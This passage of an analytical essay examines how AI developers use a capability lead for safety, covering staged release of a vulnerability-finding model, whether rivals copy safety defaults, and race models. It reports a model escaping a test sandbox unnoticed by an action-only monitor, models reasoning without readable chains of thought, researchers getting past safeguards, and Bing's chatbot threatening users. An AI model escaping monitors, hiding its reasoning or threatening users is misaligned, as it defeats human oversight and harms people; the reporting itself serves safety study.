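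In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in the ledger, only 15 more than in September. But over the same period the dashboard's total rose by 208, to 629. KIberblick compared the two and found that the larger figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix since the report, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. It is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws have a patch, though Anthropic has an interest in a higher number and VulnCheck in a striking story. Both figures are small compared with the 5,087 flaws reported.

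VulnCheck also doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. It traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is weak evidence against the programme, because exploitation would also be rare if the programme had succeeded and defenders had patched flaws before attackers learned of them. The count also leaves out flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet disclosed.

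The maintainers' accounts vary a great deal. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the original report of Mythos's findings listed five confirmed security flaws, but his team spent hours establishing that only one was real, and it was of low severity. Members of the community then looked for more and found another 18, all of low or medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

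On October 8 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as being "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check its findings. The service removes that bottleneck for Anthropic by giving the work to maintainers. Curl received 45 reports and had published 34 of them by early November, according to VulnCheck. Of those 34, the project had found that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed nine.

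Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 reports still identified some kind of bug, but that these were mostly theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. Eleven were still waiting for a fix when he wrote, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

The developer known as pancake was much more enthusiastic. He maintains radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs, largely alone and as a hobby. It has more than a million lines of code. About two weeks after he applied to OSS Scanner, he received 372 reports in one email. Each explained how to reproduce the problem, and he spotted no false alarms. He had already fixed everything an OpenAI security tool had found earlier in the year, so he was impressed by how much more Mythos found. But his project's policy is to publish and fix any known flaw within 24 hours. He had about a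 hundred more flaws to deal with than Mozilla had fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla had more than 100 developers.

### From restricted access to general release

On June 2 Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It still had no plan to release a model of this kind until it had much stronger safeguards. It said it had not yet developed these and knew of no other company that had.

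A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now strong enough. The model was at least roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and attempts to distill the model, and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also caught harmless requests, but they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a model that would not carry out cybersecurity tasks. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

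The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and longer for access to its hacking skills. During those weeks, Anthropic also used its lead to build safeguards. In the month before the release, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way past them and failed, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

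Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on June 12 the US government placed export controls on both new models, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. It said that weaker public models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, but it added a classifier to block their method. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Defenders who depend on a developer's hosted model can lose it suddenly, which is a drawback of keeping the weights private.

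In August Anthropic started helping more defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They see the findings and suggested repairs but cannot query the model directly, and a person has to approve every patch. An inventor could offer a similar service while keeping the architecture secret.

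### What made the time useful

The value of a lead depends on how fast other people can act on it. Suppose a new model finds 300 serious flaws in each of two programs, twelve weeks before attackers get a similar model, and each flaw takes one developer two weeks to fix. A company with 100 developers maintains one program and can fix all 300 flaws in six weeks. The other program has a single maintainer, who can fix only six in twelve weeks. Doubling the lead would raise that to twelve, while sending ten skilled helpers would raise it to 66 in the original twelve weeks.

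The example is simplified, since new helpers need time to learn the code and many flaws take much less than two weeks to fix. But it suggests that an inventor should find people to repair flaws before starting to look for them, and should begin with organisations that have the staff and authority to change their own software. Early access would achieve less against dangers that software patches can't fix, such as the false news that OpenAI feared from GPT-2.

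Anthropic provided most of its financial support as credits for using the model. At launch it offered up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million. In August it added a fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers, which SecurityWeek reports also came as Claude credits, worth $35 million. Maintainers can use credits to check reports and write patches, but not to pay someone to decide whether a patch is safe to release.

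## Whether followers keep the first version's safety defaults

Anthropic's control over who used Mythos Preview did not extend to the safeguards that other companies put on comparable models. An inventor who builds safety into the first version hopes to influence those companies too. The cost condition given earlier implies that followers will keep features that are useful to them, cheap to run or hard to remove. AI and older technologies now provide enough cases to see how often that happens.

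### Refusals in chatbots

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, followed instructions and declined some dangerous or offensive requests. It learned to do both from human feedback, in the same stage of training. Nearly every commercial assistant since then has done both, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard in March 2023 and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 that July.

Followers had a strong commercial reason to copy instruction training. Earlier in 2022, OpenAI had compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained this way. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Once a company had paid for the human ratings, teaching the model to refuse some requests cost little extra.

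Some followers also copied the features that made the product better but left out some or all of the refusals. In September 2023 the French company Mistral released a model trained to follow instructions and said it had no moderation mechanisms. Two months later Elon Musk's company xAI advertised its assistant, Grok, as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected, although Grok still refused some requests.

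It is also unclear how much of this was due to ChatGPT. Anthropic had published a method for training "helpful and harmless" assistants in April 2022, and in September DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules against harmful answers. Companies also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. In China, rules that took effect in August 2023 made companies responsible for what their public chatbots wrote. Most large companies would probably have added refusals even if ChatGPT had launched without them, though perhaps later and less uniformly.

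Refusals vary a lot in how well they work. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, protection still differed between companies, and testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

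Refusals last best where the developer runs the model itself. Users have removed them from many openly released models and shared the altered versions.

### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will require if it finds them. A follower can copy one in a few weeks without changing its models, so it helps to separate the document from what companies did because of it.

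Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies joined them and that twelve companies had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing by December 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, which is now called Z.ai and makes GLM-5.3. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

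Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that many companies modelled their frameworks on it. But METR was promoting such policies to the whole industry at the time, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

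Some of the safeguards themselves spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for its most capable models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. OpenAI introduced its own that July for ChatGPT Agent, under its own framework, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. At both companies, a written rule seems to have led to a working safeguard.

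The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy was a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The original version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass the same level without equivalent safeguards, and OpenAI added a comparable exception to its own framework in April 2025. Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

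The levels had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Williams and Freund report that the policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a level, since reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Companies that copied the levels inherited these problems.

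The 2026 version weakened some other commitments. Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights against theft by governments on its own, but the new version makes this a recommendation for the whole industry. It also requires a public report on risk every three to six months, which has to cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. Google DeepMind became stricter in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's reports but worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and not the reports.

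Anthropic now also promises a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost. This comes close to making the cost condition company policy. The promise therefore gives a rival influence over Anthropic only if the rival's safeguard is cheap.

California and New York now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one too. These rules make it harder for a company to abandon its framework, but the company still decides most of what goes into it.

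### Filters and missing data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter that checked each finished picture and replaced it with a black square if it looked sexual. The filter did not check for violence. It was a separate program, so anyone running the model could switch it off, and many did. Popular applications built on the model soon came without it.

In November 2022 Stability AI tried a deeper safeguard. It removed most sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, so there was no filter to switch off. Many users complained that the new model drew people badly, and within two weeks the company released version 2.1, with a looser filter on the data. Many users stayed with the older models anyway, which did not have the safeguard. This supports the claim that first versions matter, but it is discouraging because the less safe version came first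 and became the standard.

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025, had a safety default built into its training data. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so that the model would be poor at predicting or designing them. They published the weights, and later that year James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues trained the model further on viral genomes and found that this restored some of the missing ability.

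Leaving out data works better in language models, at least against moderate effort. Researchers at EleutherAI and AISI trained language models after removing material relevant to biological weapons from the training text. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as models that had the knowledge and had only been trained not to reveal it. None of these safeguards constrains a laboratory that trains its own model.

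Around the time Evo 2 was released, Epoch AI looked at about 370 biological models and found safeguards in roughly 3%, so there was little existing practice for Evo 2 to reinforce. Most of those models were older than Evo 2, so the count can't show whether later developers copied its safeguards, but it does show that they were under little pressure to.

### Readable reasoning

The first reasoning models wrote out their intermediate steps in ordinary words because this let them solve problems they could not solve in one go. Nobody had designed this as a safety feature, but it let developers read the steps, or have another AI read them, and look for signs that a model was planning to cheat or deceive.

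DeepSeek's reasoning models also reasoned in words, even though DeepSeek had copied nothing and developed its own method while OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning. An experimental version, R1-Zero, switched between languages in the middle of a problem. DeepSeek then rewarded the finished model for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of ability, because people found the result easier to read.

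In July 2025, researchers from several rival companies warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that readable reasoning was a new but fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported an encouraging early finding. Models were bad at changing what appeared in their written reasoning even when told to, so they would have had trouble hiding a plan there.

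Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models and said it had not intended this. The Stack quotes Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, as saying that AISI had found Astra's reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". Narayan thought it was too early to call this a trend.

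By December, AISI had concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated", although in May AISI had predicted the general decline.

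The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing anything down, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular thing out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models it had instructed to do this, and it has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

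In a third test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complicated steps. Still, if monitors that watch only actions are missing more escapes, losing readable reasoning matters more.

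Some of the decline comes from progress itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the better a model predicts text, the more it can work out without writing. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Astra uses a small amount of one of these, recurrent depth, which runs the model's calculations through the same layers several times before it produces the next word. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI believes recurrent depth has done minimal harm so far, but the decline is larger than known causes explain.

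Readable reasoning spread because followers needed it to make their models capable, and it is weakening as they need it less. OpenAI was first with reasoning models and among the first to weaken this feature, so it could not blame a rival's example. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the 2025 warning paper and has since warned against a race into models that nobody can monitor. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the reports the paper asked for are now filed with regulators under the European code of practice. These filings inform regulators about the loss of readable reasoning but do not prevent it.

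### Protocols that began without authentication

Bad defaults can last a long time, even though good ones often fade. The internet's networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. Engineers wrote the first version in 1989, when the internet was small and its operators mostly trusted one another, and they included no way to check whether the information a network shared was true. In 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread to other networks, and YouTube became unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

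The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) notes that experts had been warning about weaknesses in BGP, the internet's routing protocol, for more than 25 years. A partial fix, RPKI, became a standard in 2012. It lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which networks may announce a route to them, so that other networks can reject false announcements. More than a decade later, such records covered only about half of the addresses in use (Internet Society, 2024). *The Fault in Our Drafts*, a 2026 study of RPKI's own weaknesses, still describes BGP messages as carrying no proof that they are genuine.

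The White House office blames the slow progress partly on incentives, because a network that invests in the fix mostly protects other people. The incentive is especially weak at the start. If half of all addresses have records, half of all networks check them, and the two are unrelated, a typical network will reject a false announcement about a typical address only a quarter of the time. If both shares are 10%, it will do so only 1% of the time, so the first to pay for the fix get almost no benefit. Nobody can order all of the roughly 74,000 independent networks to change at once.

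Email had the same problem. The 1982 standard let anyone put any sender's address on a message. By 2012 engineers had agreed on ways to check senders, but many organisations did not use them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring the checks from anyone sending their users large amounts of mail. No company has that much power over the other networks that use BGP.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows the same pattern in AI. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data, such as a company's customer records, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within about five months. According to the first specification, Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024), authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", though developers could add their own. The omission mattered less than it would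 have otherwise, because most early MCP servers, the programs that provide these connections, ran on the user's own computer.

The gap mattered more once people put servers on the internet. On March 26, 2025, less than five months after the first specification, Model Context Protocol (2025) added an authorization framework based on OAuth, the standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Revisions in June and November tightened the framework. But Model Context Protocol still describes authorization as "OPTIONAL", and it recommends, but doesn't require, that developers who use authorization with an internet server follow the framework.

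Many MCP servers don't require authentication. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 working servers on the internet, of which 3,233, or about 41%, let anyone use their tools without identifying themselves. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. The researchers also thoroughly tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

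*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a more alarming figure: 92% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Some of those servers were protected in other ways, such as with a secret key, so fewer than 92% were open to everyone. More than 40% of the servers in the study disappeared within three days, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

Few servers were on the internet before March 2025, so developers probably built most of the open ones after the fix, and the first specification may not be entirely to blame. Developers may have copied older examples or skipped an optional step that took extra work. Zhou and colleagues think the rapid changes to the specification may help explain the uneven security. Nobody has compared MCP with a similar protocol that required authentication from the first day, so we don't know how much influence the first version had.

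### Volvo's three-point seat belt

The three-point seat belt is the most encouraging case, although even here copying was slow and depended partly on laws. In the 1950s Volvo prepared its cars for a belt that ran diagonally across the chest. It worked poorly because the buckle sat against the ribs and could injure the organs behind them. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejector seats, designed a belt that crossed both the chest and the hips and could be fastened with one hand.

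Volvo Cars said in a 2009 press release that it made the three-point seatbelt standard in the front seats of two models in the Nordic countries in 1959, and of all its cars by 1963. Customers were sceptical at first. Volvo had patented the design but let every other manufacturer use it. According to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*, Volvo took credit for the belt and asked for no royalties. Volvo also tested the belt against every other kind then available and used the results to promote it.

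The open patent removed one cost of copying the belt, but it didn't make other companies want to. American manufacturers sold safety features mainly as options, and Congress passed a law in 1966 that led to compulsory belts in new cars from 1968. By then Volvo had been fitting three-point belts at a reasonable price for nine years and still selling cars, which must have made the rule easier to defend. It is impossible to say how many companies would have followed Volvo without the rule.

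In the early 1980s, only about one in seven Americans in the front seats wore the belts fitted in their cars. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear them. Other states followed, and by 1990 about half of people in the front seats wore a belt. A decade before New York's law, most new American cars in the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this so much that by the end of 1974 Congress had banned regulators from requiring it.

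### What separates the features that lasted

The table compares the safety features by the things that might explain what happened to them.

| Safety default | Benefit to the follower | Effort to do without it | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in chatbots | Fewer scandals, business customers | Little when training a new model | China, from 2023 | Widely kept, at varying strength |
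| Safety frameworks | Reputation, readiness for regulation | Almost none | US states and EU, from 2025 | Document kept, promise to pause dropped |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Little for private users | Minutes | None at release | Widely dropped |
| Evo 2's missing data | Little | Data and further training | None | Ability partly restored |
| Readable reasoning | Large at first, now shrinking | Falls as models improve | EU reporting only | Eroding |
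| Three-point belt | Small at first, larger once buyers cared | Almost none in a new car | US, from 1968 | Kept everywhere |

Usefulness to the follower explains more of these results than anything else. It explains why instruction training and readable reasoning spread, and why readable reasoning is now fading. But this explanation rests on a few well-known cases and partly on hindsight, since it is easy to call a feature useful once everyone has adopted it.

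Making a safety feature hard to remove protects it only if people have to start with the model that has it. Stable Diffusion's users could go back to an older model. An inventor who wants a structural safeguard to last therefore has to include it in the first version that becomes available.

Law has worked well, but slowly. It took about nine years to require seat belts and two to require safety frameworks, and in each case companies had already shown that the measure was practical. A lead of a few months will end long before a law can be passed, but the inventor can use it to produce the working example that a later law would need.

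It also matters whether followers copy the first version itself or only the idea. Developers who build on MCP use its specification, so a requirement in the first version would have reached nearly all of them. The leading AI companies mostly take one another's ideas and build their own systems, so they don't copy features that aren't part of the idea. Readable reasoning reached DeepSeek because it came with the method. If an inventor expects rivals to make the discovery independently, the only safety properties likely to reach them without publication are those that come from whatever makes the system work.

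Where systems have to work together, a few early developers can make a safe default compulsory without any law. The 2015 standard for HTTP/2, a faster way of loading web pages, left encryption optional. The makers of the main browsers supported only the encrypted version, so website owners who wanted the extra speed had to encrypt their pages. An AI protocol could spread a safeguard this way, but a new architecture probably couldn't, because a model without the safeguard would work even if no one else's system accepted it.

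## Whether holding back slows rivals or hands them the lead

Most ways of using a lead for safety slow the leader down. If rivals slow down too, the leader gets more time for safety work and loses little of its lead, but if they carry on, a less careful developer may overtake it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a simple mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

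c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5. The gap between them, Δ, is 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.3, so winning is worth at most s − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to race as long as

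s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. If e is 1, that level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader can choose complete safety only if its lead is at least e.

This assumes that the leader wants to win. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if the leader insists on complete safety regardless, but the answer follows from their rules. With e at 1, the follower wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, because it has no reason to cut safety further. The chance of disaster is then about 30%, much lower than if the leader had fought to stay ahead. If there is also a third team with a capability of 0.4, only 0.1 behind the second, the second team has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster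 rises to 90%.

So the danger of giving up first place depends partly on how close the remaining teams are to each other. In October 2026 Google was about six weeks behind OpenAI by the crude conversion used earlier, so if Anthropic had dropped out, those two would have been in a close race.

### More teams, more hostility and more information

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. The chance of disaster is then

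1 − μ/(en)

A larger μ makes the race safer because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. The table applies the paper's formulas for three states of knowledge, with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
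| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams and their hostility toward each other. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A team that doesn't know where it stands takes the same moderate precautions whether the race is close or not.

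These results have exceptions. If enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own. And when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The result about information counts against the earlier suggestion that laboratories should find ways to prove how far ahead they are. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and an agreement could let teams choose more safety than they would while racing. A team that doesn't know how far along its rival is may also overestimate it and cut more corners than it needs to, a harm their model leaves out.

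The model also assumes a single finish line. That might be right for superintelligence, but so far AI companies have been able to lose the lead and win it back. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. A company that believes it can recover from second place has more room to be careful.

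### When safety research makes a race riskier

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows why a race might not become less dangerous even if safety measures slow development less. In its model, two countries decide when to use a technology they do not fully understand, and whether to use a powerful version or a weaker, safer one. Waiting lets them learn more about the technology.

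Suppose the weaker version of a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful version has a 30% chance. A cautious country chooses the weaker version. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 10%, and the country accepts that risk and switches. The powerful version has become safer, but the chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 10% because the country switched. Economists call this risk compensation. If the researchers could reduce the powerful version's risk to 1%, switching would lower the chance of disaster.

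Partial safety improvements are more likely to backfire between countries that are not very hostile, because these countries still avoid the most dangerous version of the technology. Bitter enemies may already be using it, in which case any improvement helps. An inventor who publishes half-finished safety methods could therefore encourage a careful rival to take more risks without making a reckless one more dangerous.

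In the same model, whether a leader should let a rival catch up depends on how hostile the two are and how far behind the rival is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the rival is far behind, the rival won't use the risky technology unless it draws level, so holding back increases the danger. But a very hostile rival that is only slightly behind may gamble on a version it doesn't understand, since that is its only chance of winning. Letting it catch up reduces the danger, because it can then compete without gambling.

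A leader may also be able to get a follower to hold back by offering something in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. No one has to enforce the pact, because each side is better off keeping it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. A model by RAND, an American research organisation, gives a more pessimistic result for the race to artificial general intelligence, suggesting that countries will continue to have reasons to speed up.

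### The chatbot Anthropic did not release

The best-known case of a company holding back while ahead is Anthropic's in 2022. By that summer, Anthropic had a working chatbot, the first version of Claude, but decided not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research. The company started deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In December 2022 Anthropic published a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This was useful safety work, but it is hard to say how much of it depended on the delay, since a company can do research on a model while selling it.

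Amodei said in a 2026 interview, reported by NDTV, that Anthropic held back because it feared a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic saw no reason to keep waiting. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months", but he called the decision to wait very expensive commercially and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

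Amodei may be right about the few months, but he leaves out what OpenAI was doing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report from June 2026, draws on four people familiar with the events. OpenAI already had similar projects, and at one point it considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, the company heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff to get a competing product out as fast as possible, and they released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

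In an earlier online forum debate about whether Anthropic deserved credit for waiting, one participant guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but put the probability at only about 30%. The Reuters report supports the idea that rumours influenced OpenAI, but not that ChatGPT exists because of them. Others in the debate argued that the launch was OpenAI's decision, and that Anthropic had passed up publicity and investment it could easily have had.

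The dates allow a rough estimate of how long the restraint delayed the public race. Suppose Anthropic could have launched Claude in mid-August 2022, and OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT in mid-March 2023 if it had heard no rumour. Perfect secrecy would then have delayed the race by seven months. ChatGPT actually launched three and a half months after mid-August, so the rumour removed about half of the possible delay. Seven months is a high estimate of what secrecy could have achieved, because March was only one of the dates OpenAI considered, and Google or another company might have moved first.

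Anthropic had withheld the model without keeping it fully secret, so OpenAI could learn that a competing chatbot existed. But Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision until March 2023, and in November 2022 OpenAI had no good way of knowing whether Anthropic was holding back for safety or about to launch.

The setback for Anthropic was large but temporary. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, mainly through business customers and its programming tool, Claude Code. A small inventor might not survive being behind for that long.

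Some people who spoke with Amodei in 2022 came away believing that Anthropic had a lasting policy of releasing only models weaker than the best public ones. Employees later said this was at most a general aim. Such an informal aim gives rivals little reason to slow down, because they can't tell when it has lapsed.

### GPT-4 and Bing

OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-4, that winter, but its partner released it early. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent about six months making it safer. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's own tests, the finished version was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden material. OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023.

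Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had the right to use its models. On February 7 it launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot, and began letting in people from a waiting list. The chatbot soon insulted some users and threatened others, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it for five weeks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites press reports about the threats and one that described Microsoft and Google as choosing speed over caution.

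OpenAI's safety work was still useful, since far more people used the finished model than had tried the Bing preview. But OpenAI didn't manage to finish that work before the public could use the model, which was the most cautious part of its plan, even though no rival had matched GPT-4. It had shared control of the release with Microsoft, which was trying to take customers from Google. An inventor who needs someone else's money or computers should settle who can decide on a release before accepting them.

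### Followers who depend on the leader

So far, we have assumed that the follower moves at the same speed whatever the leader does. That is unrealistic if the follower gets much of its progress from the leader. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer new methods and models to steal.

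They estimate that American companies lead in raw capability by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. These figures imply how much China's progress depends on the leaders. If Chinese companies are six months behind and would need twelve months to close the gap alone, they would be moving at half their present speed. They would move at a third of that speed if the gap were four months, and at two-thirds if it were eight.

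| Follower's speed without the leader's help | Time to close a six-month gap |
|---|---|
| As fast as before | 6 months |
| Half as fast | 12 months |
| A quarter as fast | 24 months |

The estimate of a year is an untested judgement, and a follower might replace some of what it now borrows by doing more of its own research. But it is plausible that holding back ideas, as well as models, slows followers. Daily Sabah reports that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. If OpenAI had kept those models to itself, Anthropic would probably have started later.

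Poor security strengthens the argument, as Greenblatt and Larsen noted, and American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined government. Lifland and colleagues think a country that slowed its capability work and hurried to improve security might have a larger lead by the time its systems became superhuman. They also point out that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

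The argument is about a whole country, and it is much weaker for one company. If only Anthropic stopped, followers could keep distilling OpenAI's and Google's models, and those two companies do most of their own research anyway. The argument holds for a single developer only when that developer is the main source of what its followers use.

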